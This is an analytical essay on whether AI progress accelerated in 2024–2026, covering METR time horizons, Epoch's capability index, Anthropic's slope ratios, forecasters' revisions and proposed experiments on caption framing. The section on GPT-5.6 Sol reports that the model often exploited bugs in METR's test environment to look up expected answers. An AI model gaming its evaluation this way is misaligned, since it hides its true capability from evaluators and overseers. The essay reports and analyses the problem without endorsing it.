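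The three measures, out of four, that accelerated are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate results would be. Epoch's mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, so an error in one of those benchmarks could affect both. All four measures also cover many of the same models. METR's horizons are the most independent of the three, because METR wrote or timed its own tasks.

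METR's series may also have an artefact that coincides with the apparent speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. In Epoch AI's list of figures from METR's original suite, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 29.6 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all of the growth in what looks like the first year of the faster trend was therefore in the range where growth was easiest.

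Growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if this were the whole explanation. The horizon doubled about every 107 days between Claude 3 Opus and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about every 108 days from there to o3, which reached 91 minutes in April 2025. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last model of each stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these abilities to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. A simple rescaling cannot create or remove a bend, so the bend in METR's chart does not seem to come from measuring ability in minutes.

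Differences in how people estimated task lengths can distort the measured growth rate more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days. They think this is partly because annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which makes weaker models' time horizons too short and growth since then look too fast. METR timed people on most of its own tasks, which reduces this problem. When Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was still about 20% faster than growth since 2019.

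### One break or a curve

A forecaster who accepts that progress sped up must still judge whether it will keep speeding up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the newer version of METR's data: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. AI reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028 on average with the straight line and in November 2027 with the quadratic.

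Most of the newer data come from after the supposed break, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether the break happened. When the author added the older results, a "well-known" kink appeared that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve. A METR researcher replied that the more exotic shapes would probably fit the record since 2019 poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best.

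Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve for METR's horizons. That seems too confident if it means the rate cannot change again, given how well Epoch's upward-bending curves predicted. But it is a reasonable warning against inferring continuing acceleration from one change of pace. In Epoch's September 2026 update, the ECI record for reasoning models follows a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Many of those models were released after METR first suggested a speed-up, so the results are also the best evidence against the claim that analysts chose the break to suit the data.

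### What forecasters could have known

In mid-2024, a forecaster had almost no reason to think AI progress was speeding up. Neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI existed yet. In Epoch AI's latest table, the highest ECI score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Even with those scores, a forecaster would have had more reason to suspect a slowdown. We now date the acceleration to around that time only because of models that came later.

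By early 2025, o1 had come out and METR had published its first series. There was good reason to take the possibility of a faster trend seriously, but seven models were too few to establish it. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, the long-run rate, it grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year. If it doubles every 143 days, it grows by a factor of 5.9. A forecaster who gave both rates equal weight on a logarithmic scale would have expected a factor of about 4.5. A forecast of 3.4 or 5.9 was also defensible, as long as the forecaster left a wide margin around it.

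In 2026, it is hard to defend a forecast of the ECI or METR's horizons that extends the average pace from before 2024. The faster pace has lasted two years and has held up on data that analysts had not seen when they first proposed it. Forecasters can still reasonably disagree about whether the change was a jump, a bend or a curve, and about how much of it came from reasoning models. They can disagree even more about work whose results can't be checked automatically, because none of Epoch's four measures tests it.

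## How forecasters responded to surprising models in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who agree that AI progress sped up in 2024 still have to decide how to interpret a model that performs above the faster trend. They had to do this several times between November 2025 and November 2026, and later results now allow a partial check on their conclusions.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and its other scores

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. METR first estimated its 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record. The upper end of that estimate's confidence interval was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

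Shortly before, METR had estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called that result on-trend. Opus 4.5 was 0.8 doublings above it. If results scatter by one doubling, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of a level shift by at most 1.4.

Much of the gap came from the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, so its curve has a steepness β of about 0.6. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of roughly half an hour and a β of about 0.8. With that steeper curve, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. Commenters on LessWrong noticed that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen, which probably explains its flatter curve. A logistic curve has to fall as tasks get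 longer, so it can only fit such results by flattening, which raises the 50% horizon.

One analyst on the forum argued that people were reading too much into the result. The analyst thought a horizon of 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic, given the size of Opus 4.5's lead on other benchmarks. Nobody could check the calculation, which the analyst had done with GPT-5.2 in a private workspace, but the public ECI supports the general point. Although Opus 4.5 set a record for time horizon, Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 150.0, three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days earlier.

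The analyst also expected GPT-5.2 to get a high horizon because of the mix of tasks in METR's suite. Its horizon was high, at about six hours, since Lee describes Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. But a real acceleration in capability would also have produced a high horizon.

In January METR measured Opus 4.5 again on its new suite and got 320 minutes. Even if the March correction lowered this by the full 20%, it would still be about 256 minutes. The first estimate was therefore not a fluke of the older task set, although the two suites overlap. The new measurement doesn't refute the analyst's estimate of 190 to 210 minutes either, because that range is still inside METR's interval, which starts at 170.

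Another commenter had bet Daniel Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before eight hours, and conceded as soon as the first estimate came out that they would probably lose. By METR's central estimates, they were right to concede, since Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. But the commenter had changed their mind a lot based on a single noisy data point.

### Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

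Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Globaia's *The Acceleration*, which replots METR's data, shows it at roughly 17. METR's suite was near the limit of what it could measure, so the debate shifted to Anthropic's version of the ECI, sometimes called the AECI.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares few models and benchmarks with Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

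To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the index at the release of an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means no change of pace. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which it describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic tried three breakpoints:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
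|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

A simplified case shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose every model lies exactly on the old line except the last one, which is J points above it. If the old slope is b and the break comes T years before the last model, a line from the break to that model gives a ratio of

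1 + J / (b × T)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year. With those figures, the formula gives 1.8 for a break at Sonnet 4.5, 2.2 at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 at Opus 4.6. A break one week before the announcement would give 23. The jump is the same size each time, but a later break spreads it over less time. (Anthropic's own ratios differ from these because its other models don't lie exactly on the line, and because it seems to have re-estimated the index in between.)

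The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the highest ratio and gave the most dramatic reading. It multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of ordinary progress. The scores on Anthropic's graph rose by about 8 points, or roughly six months' worth, and the post noted the mismatch. If the horizon doubled every three months, 8.6 months of progress would raise it from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours.

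The blogger then asked what would happen if horizons kept doubling every month. By the end of 2026 they would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The blogger called this hypothetical unlikely and concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Later estimates are far below those figures. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the same held for the 50% horizon and for Anthropic's index, an 8-point rise would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about 36 hours. He also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the most powerful models available in November at 30 to 40 hours. Both estimates are rough, but they would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred to be consistent with a monthly doubling.

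### Why Opus 4.7 did not settle the matter

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. If Mythos Preview had marked a lasting shift for every new model, Opus 4.7 should have scored nearly 6 points above the line, so its score looks like evidence that the jump was isolated.

The two models may not belong to the same series, which weakens the evidence. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview was the first of a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If its lead came from size, a smaller model could fall on the old trend line even if every later model in the larger tier fell above it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human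 research and withheld the details. It wrote that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

Opus 4.7 is somewhat better evidence on whether Mythos Preview had already sped up Anthropic's research. Apparently it had not sped it up enough to make the next release more capable. But Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, and must have been nearly finished by the time of the announcement. That gap is short even if staff had already used Mythos Preview internally for some time.

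Anthropic also pointed out that Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that advance its frontier. This makes sense for tracking the best available model, but it also means that ordinary releases after an exceptional one cannot lower the ratio until one of them sets a record.

### Catching up or speeding up

In April, Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and Mythos Preview looked much less unusual on that scale. The blogger who had written about eight months of progress found that at least one older model was in the wrong place on Naam's graph, so the conversion isn't reliable. Naam made a better argument in November. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks much of the speedup came from catching up with the frontier.

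Readers can test this on the public ECI without converting anything. Epoch lists no score for Mythos Preview among the April 2026 models, but it scored the Anthropic models that came before and after it. The last column compares those models with Epoch's line for record-setting reasoning models, which rises by 14.2 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from the frontier line |
|---|---|---|---|
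| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. The frontier as a whole stayed on its earlier trend, so the acceleration appears in a plot of Anthropic's models but not in a plot of every company's record scores. These rates use only the first and last model of each period, and each score has an interval several points wide, but the pattern fits Naam's interpretation well up to June.

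Similarly, companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts out ten times larger and the two grow steadily at 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate once it accounts for most of the total.

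### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Forecasters could not agree on whether the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was high. The model often exploited bugs in METR's test environment, as an earlier section described. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how it treated the attempts in which the model did this. For comparison, extending the trend since 2023 from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives about 18 hours in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

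| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.7 doublings below |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.0 doublings above |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 3.9 doublings above |

GPT-5.6 looks slightly disappointing to a forecaster who applies the first rule. On that basis, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* ranks the model level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. Under the last rule, the same runs look like the largest jump METR has ever recorded.

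All three numbers are open to doubt. Counting the cheating attempts as successes overstates what the model can do, because looking up the expected answer doesn't give a user working software. Counting them as failures probably understates it, since the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Discarding them removes the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of work.

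On the ECI, a broad index, Epoch scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, about 2 points below the frontier line for the model's release date. This score does not support the idea of a leap of two to four doublings.

The figures of 11.3 hours and 270 hours rest on different definitions of success, so two people who quote them are reporting different results rather than framing the same result differently. A reader who sees only one figure has no way to know this. A forecasting question such as "Will any model have a 50% horizon above 40 hours by August 2026?" could resolve either way on these runs unless the organiser had fixed the scoring rule beforehand.

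### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best later evidence on Mythos Preview. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia reads the rates off METR's chart as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since.

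In April, placing the break at Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 had given later slopes of 29.6 and 28.8, while placing it at Opus 4.6 had given 67.4. With half a year of extra data, the slopes from the two longer windows look almost exactly right. The slope from the short window looks far too high, as one would expect of a line that depended on essentially two models. The check is not fully independent, because the data overlap and come from the same company's index.

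Much of the new evidence concerns models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure mainly by including newer internal models.

A single jump could explain more of this than one might think. Suppose the index grows by 15 points a year and jumps once by 5.8 points, halfway through a year of evenly spaced models. A straight line fitted to that year rises by

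15 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 23.7 points

or 1.6 times the old rate, which is inside METR's interval. The fitted slope alone therefore can't rule out a single step. The positions of the individual models are more informative. After a single step, the later ones should follow a line parallel to the old one, and thezvi argues that the internal models do not.

Here too, the estimate depends on which companies are included. Globaia reports that adding other developers' models lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. METR thinks this figure may be more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, but too low if the other companies' earlier models were more specialised for these benchmarks. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

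One newer piece of public evidence suggests that Anthropic was not only catching up. If it had been, it should have slowed to the frontier's pace once it reached the frontier, around June by the table above. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2, from November, an ECI of 174. Epoch's line reaches only about 168 by then, so the model is about five months ahead of it. Epoch has refitted the index since September, which can shift scores by a few points. Fable 5.2 is also just one model, and forecasters have no later results to help them judge it.

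METR also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up in October came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without scaling up training any faster, but they imply that AI caused different shares of the speed-up.

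Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

An earlier METR experiment suggests that models were not yet contributing much on their own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. This agrees with Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

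### Asking staff how much faster they work

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them, and the wording of a question became a point of dispute. In an informal Slack poll about Mythos Preview, 130 people estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. They chose from a list of options, and the question's example of a 1.25-fold gain may have anchored some answers. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already listed "survey framing" among its reasons for giving little weight to a staff survey.

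By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated the gain at about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence. The rise between the two polls would be more informative than either figure alone if the wording, options and respondents had stayed the same, which is doubtful for opt-in polls.

Forecasters who agreed on the gain in individual productivity could still disagree about how much it speeds up research. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.75. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Greenblatt's estimate implies an exponent of 0.40 and Anthropic's implies 0.19. A fourfold gain would then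 speed up progress by a factor of 1.75 using Greenblatt's exponent or 1.3 using Anthropic's, and a twelvefold gain would speed it up by 2.7 or 1.6.

### How the AI 2027 authors revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has the best-documented changes of mind. It moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again, for different reasons.

The first change in forecasts came from a new forecasting model rather than a new AI model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

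News coverage then made the delay look larger. According to Longterm Wiki, the project complained in a clarification that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared its old most likely years with its new medians. Medians tend to fall later than most likely years.

In August 2026 the authors reported slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence. They had improved both their modelling and their evidence since the previous update, and the published dates don't show how much each contributed to the change. To find out, one would have to run the old model on the new data.

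The revision of 10 November is much easier to attribute, because the authors named METR's assessment as its biggest single source. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that could do all the research work of an AI company, went from about 2030 to 2027. All six authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even the most bullish of them had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance.

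They fed METR's estimates into their existing model. If progress runs at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds it up by

2^0.8 = 1.74

They estimated that this was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In December 2025, they had pushed their dates back because they assumed AI would speed up research only modestly before it could automate coding. METR's findings contradicted that assumption.

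New data prompted the revision, but its size depended on how the authors interpreted the data. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all companies and the same 80%, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Globaia reports that, in the authors' model, progress in 2027 equals about two years at the old pace if the present speed holds, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who write the newsletter Scheme, argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the true speed-up is between 1.2 and 1.5, they expect superintelligence around 2030.

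Others changed their minds less. According to the blogger Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the people making big revisions had ignored what the companies were already saying, and asks them, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?"

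His question is close to the subject of framing, but it can't be answered from these revisions because the forecasters got the new data points, METR's interpretation of them and its summary, "two years of historical progress over the last year", all at once. They also read one another's reactions. Those who trust METR had good reason to revise their forecasts more than those who don't, particularly with so much of the evidence removed. The LEAP panel can't serve as a comparison group because the Institute asked it about timelines in the spring, months before the assessment.

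Nobody knows what Lifland would have forecast if METR had led with 1.4 for all companies instead of 1.9 for Anthropic. He and his colleagues examined both the estimate and its uncertainty, so the choice of headline probably affected them less than it affected someone who read only that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

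## How calibration exercises could detect framing effects

If captions or question wording have distorted AI forecasts, the forecasts that have since resolved might show signs of it. That record is short, and most of the misses are in the same direction.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, and tried to change one another's minds. Kučinskas and colleagues checked the near-term forecasts in a report the institute published in September 2025, and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Experts had given probabilities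 of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI went on to reach, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups had given even lower probabilities to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Experts had put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 2%.

LEAP's experts made the same kind of error about LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Models may do worse on later sets, but the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least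 19 points too low.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year, so nobody can score the answers until then. The 80% horizon is a sensible target because it should stay within the range of METR's tasks for longer than the 50% horizon. But METR added new tasks in November, so the resolution could depend on which set of tasks the Institute uses.

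### Why low forecasts don't point to framing

An expert can forecast too low for reasons that have nothing to do with presentation. In early 2025, METR's long-run doubling time was 207 days. Someone who extended that trend for a year, when horizons in fact doubled every 143 days, would have been too low by

365/143 − 365/207 = 0.8 doublings

Trend damping would produce the same error in a forecaster who noticed the faster growth but drew it 31% too flat. A cautious forecaster could have identified the right trend and then subtracted 0.8 doublings because technology often disappoints. Another might have been about to give the right answer when a newsletter called the latest results a blip. All four would have written down the same number, although a frame misled only the newsletter's reader.

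General pessimism about technology probably doesn't fully explain why the tournament's participants underestimated AI, because they overestimated some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen. Damping, a real acceleration, framing, and pessimism about AI in particular could still be explanations.

More benchmarks of the same kind won't separate these explanations, because their scores depend largely on one underlying trend. When n forecast errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

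n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, three benchmarks provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty provide as much as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand provide slightly less than two would. The record is therefore decent evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in these years, but much weaker evidence that they habitually underestimate it.

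When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, Murphy and colleagues showed every respondent a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. The low baseline may have lowered that forecast, or experts may have ignored it. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no comparison group that saw a different baseline.

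### Movement before accuracy

An organiser can test whether a frame changes forecasts by randomly assigning experts to two groups, without waiting for outcomes. Suppose 300 experts look at METR's complete chart and forecast the longest time horizon a year from now. Half see a caption above the chart saying that the newest result may be noise, and the other half see one saying that it may be the start of a new trend. If the typical forecast is 24 hours in one group and 39 in the other, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, the organiser can conclude that the caption changed the forecasts.

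Outcomes are needed only to learn which caption led to more accurate forecasts. Here, waiting a year would yield a single result. If the horizon turned out to be 45 hours, the "new trend" group would have been more accurate, but one result is little help in deciding which caption to trust next time. The AI Impacts surveys have a similar problem with their two question formats.

Calibration exercises can ask experts to guess their colleagues' median forecast, which can be checked immediately. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey that asked AI researchers when an AI system with subjective experience will exist, and what they thought their fellow researchers' median answer would be. In the fixed-year group, 269 people guessed the median probability for 2034. The typical guess was 50%, but the true median was 25%. In the fixed-probability group, 248 people guessed the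 median year for a 50% chance, and both the typical guess and the true median were 2050, though some very late guesses pulled the mean guess to 2074. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the format caused this difference or something particular to beliefs about AI experience did. The method would work just as well for forecasts of capability, though it measures how well experts know their colleagues rather than how well they understand AI.

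Researchers in other fields have already randomised details of this kind. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* reports predictions about three studies in development economics. The organisers randomly varied the reference values they showed, the units, the slider's range, and whether people used a slider or typed a number. Forecasts were mostly robust to these changes, but people with a wider slider gave higher forecasts throughout the distribution. A slider for METR's time horizon could reasonably end at 100 hours or at 10,000, so an organiser who wants to test captions should give everyone the same range or randomise the range too.

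### A back-test with the names removed

With old data, an organiser can measure both how much forecasts move and how accurate they are in one sitting, because the outcomes are already known. The organiser would collect real benchmark histories and cut each one off just after a result far above its trend. They should write down what counts as "far above" before anyone looks at the later results. A workable rule is that the result lies above a line fitted only to the earlier points by more than twice the usual scatter around that line.

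Next, the organiser would hide what the series is by giving the chart a neutral title, replacing the dates with numbered periods, and multiplying all the values by an arbitrary constant, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Scores in percent cannot exceed 100, so the organiser can convert them to odds before multiplying. Each participant would then see the chart on a logarithmic axis and forecast the value four periods after the last point.

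A third of the participants would read "The latest result may be noise", a third would read "The latest result may be the start of a new trend", and the rest would get no caption. The word "may" keeps both captions true of every series. It might be better to tell only half the participants that a computer chose the caption at random, because readers outside the experiment take captions as hints. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any effect comes from taking the caption as a hint.

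The organiser would also randomly vary how the series ends. Some participants would see the real outlier, some would see the chart without it, and some would see a value on the old trend in its place. Comparing the first and third groups would best measure the outlier's influence, because their charts have the same number of points and end in the same period. The second group's forecasts would show what people would have predicted before the outlier appeared.

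If the organiser removes a real jump from a chart and that jump lasted, a participant who sensibly extends the old trend will score badly for failing to predict it. The organiser can therefore use altered charts to measure how forecasts move, but shouldn't score those forecasts for accuracy. Participants also need a warning that some charts contain altered values, and that warning may itself make them suspicious of a high point.

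### Asking for a whole distribution

LEAP usually asks forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A test of captions should add the 5th and 95th, because the median alone can exaggerate a small change in belief or miss a change in the tails. For example, a forecaster might expect the next value to be close to 16 hours if the outlier was a one-off and close to 64 hours if it was a lasting shift. Raising the chance of a lasting shift only slightly, from 45% to 55%, would move the median from just above 16 hours to just below 64. A caption could also make the forecaster drop a 10% chance of a much larger value without changing the median, and only the upper percentiles would reveal this.

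The organiser can score each percentile separately. For a percentile τ, a stated value q and an outcome y, both measured in doublings, a standard rule is

loss = τ·(y − q) if y is at or above q  
loss = (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y is below q

For the 75th percentile, a value one doubling below the outcome has a loss of 0.75, and a value one doubling above it has a loss of 0.25. People therefore minimise their expected loss by reporting their true 75th percentile, the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding. Averaging the loss over the five percentiles gives one score per forecast, which penalises both a bad central estimate and a range that is too narrow or too wide.

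The interface people use to enter their answers also matters. *The performance comparison paper* compares several interfaces for drawing a full distribution. Participants reached their best accuracy fastest with a click-and-drag interface, which they also rated best, though most differences in the ratings were not significant. Another interface started with a bell-shaped curve on the screen, and its users began ahead but improved more slowly than users of any other interface. In a study of captions, a ready-made curve would suggest an answer in addition to the caption, so a blank screen seems safer.

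### What to compare

Here are invented results for part of the exercise. Each number is the average forecast, in doublings above the old trend.

| | No caption | "May be noise" | "May be a new trend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last point on the trend | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Last point two doublings above it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Effect of the high point | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

When the chart includes the outlier, forecasts under the two captions differ by one doubling. They differ by 0.3 doublings even when the last point is unremarkable, presumably because talk of new trends makes people more optimistic about any series. The remaining 0.7 is the interaction between caption and outlier, meaning how much the caption changes the weight people give to the surprising result. An experiment without the top row (the charts with no outlier) could not have separated these two effects.

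A regression can estimate all of this at once:

y = a + b·N + c·T + d·O + e·(N·O) + f·(T·O) + person + series + error

N is 1 for the noise caption, T is 1 for the trend caption and O is 1 for the outlier; each is 0 otherwise. In the table, c is 0.2, d is 1.0, e is −0.3 and f is 0.4. The person and series terms account for people who are optimistic about everything and series that look steep to everyone. A framing effect specific to outliers would appear in e and f. If only b and c differed from zero, captions would affect forecasts, but not by changing how people read a surprising result.

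Nine combinations and five percentiles allow dozens of comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance. The organiser should therefore announce the main comparison in advance. A reasonable choice would be the difference between forecasts under the two captions when the outlier is shown, with the interaction between caption and outlier as the second comparison.

### How many people it takes

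Detecting a difference δ between two groups, when individual forecasts have a standard deviation of σ, takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

people per group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, about two thirds of people are within a factor of 2.8 of the average. To detect a shift of half a doubling, which is a factor of 1.4, the organiser needs 16 × 9 = 144 people per group.

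The two groups need 288 experts in total, and LEAP's expert panel has 339 members. But that count includes everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys, and Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts finishing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, so a single round might well have too few. With the panel's 60 superforecasters split in two, the exercise could detect only a shift of at least about 1.1 doublings, or a factor of 2.1. With its 1,400 members of the public, it could detect a shift of 0.23 doublings, or 17%, but governments don't ask for their forecasts.

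A larger sample of experts is feasible. The survey on subjective experience drew answers from 269 and 248 researchers, and an exercise with two groups of those sizes and the same spread could detect a shift of about 0.37 doublings. Detecting an effect as small as the 1% that Harvey and Reimers found for profits and losses would take about 170,000 people per group. No organiser will find that many AI experts, but an effect that small wouldn't matter to anyone who uses the forecasts.

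The interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences and so has twice the variance. Detecting an interaction of half a doubling takes 288 people in each of four cells, or 1,152 in all.

Organisers can reduce the number of people they need by first asking everyone to forecast a different series, shown without a caption. If those forecasts correlate at 0.7 with the main ones, adjusting for them removes 49% of the variance, and the simple comparison requires 74 people per group instead of 144.

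### Several captions per person

A bigger saving comes from showing each person several series, some with one caption and some with the other. A person who is optimistic about everything is then optimistic under both captions, and the optimism cancels out. Say that the standard deviation of 1.5 consists of a personal lean of 1.0 and other variation of 1.12, which gives 1.0² + 1.12² ≈ 1.5². If everyone forecasts four series under each caption, the variance of a person's average difference is

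2 × 1.12² / 4 ≈ 0.63

and about 20 people are enough to detect half a doubling, compared with 288 in the two-group design. The true requirement would be higher, because some people respond more to captions than others do. The series differ too. If the effect of a caption varies from one series to another, adding people doesn't make eight series any more representative.

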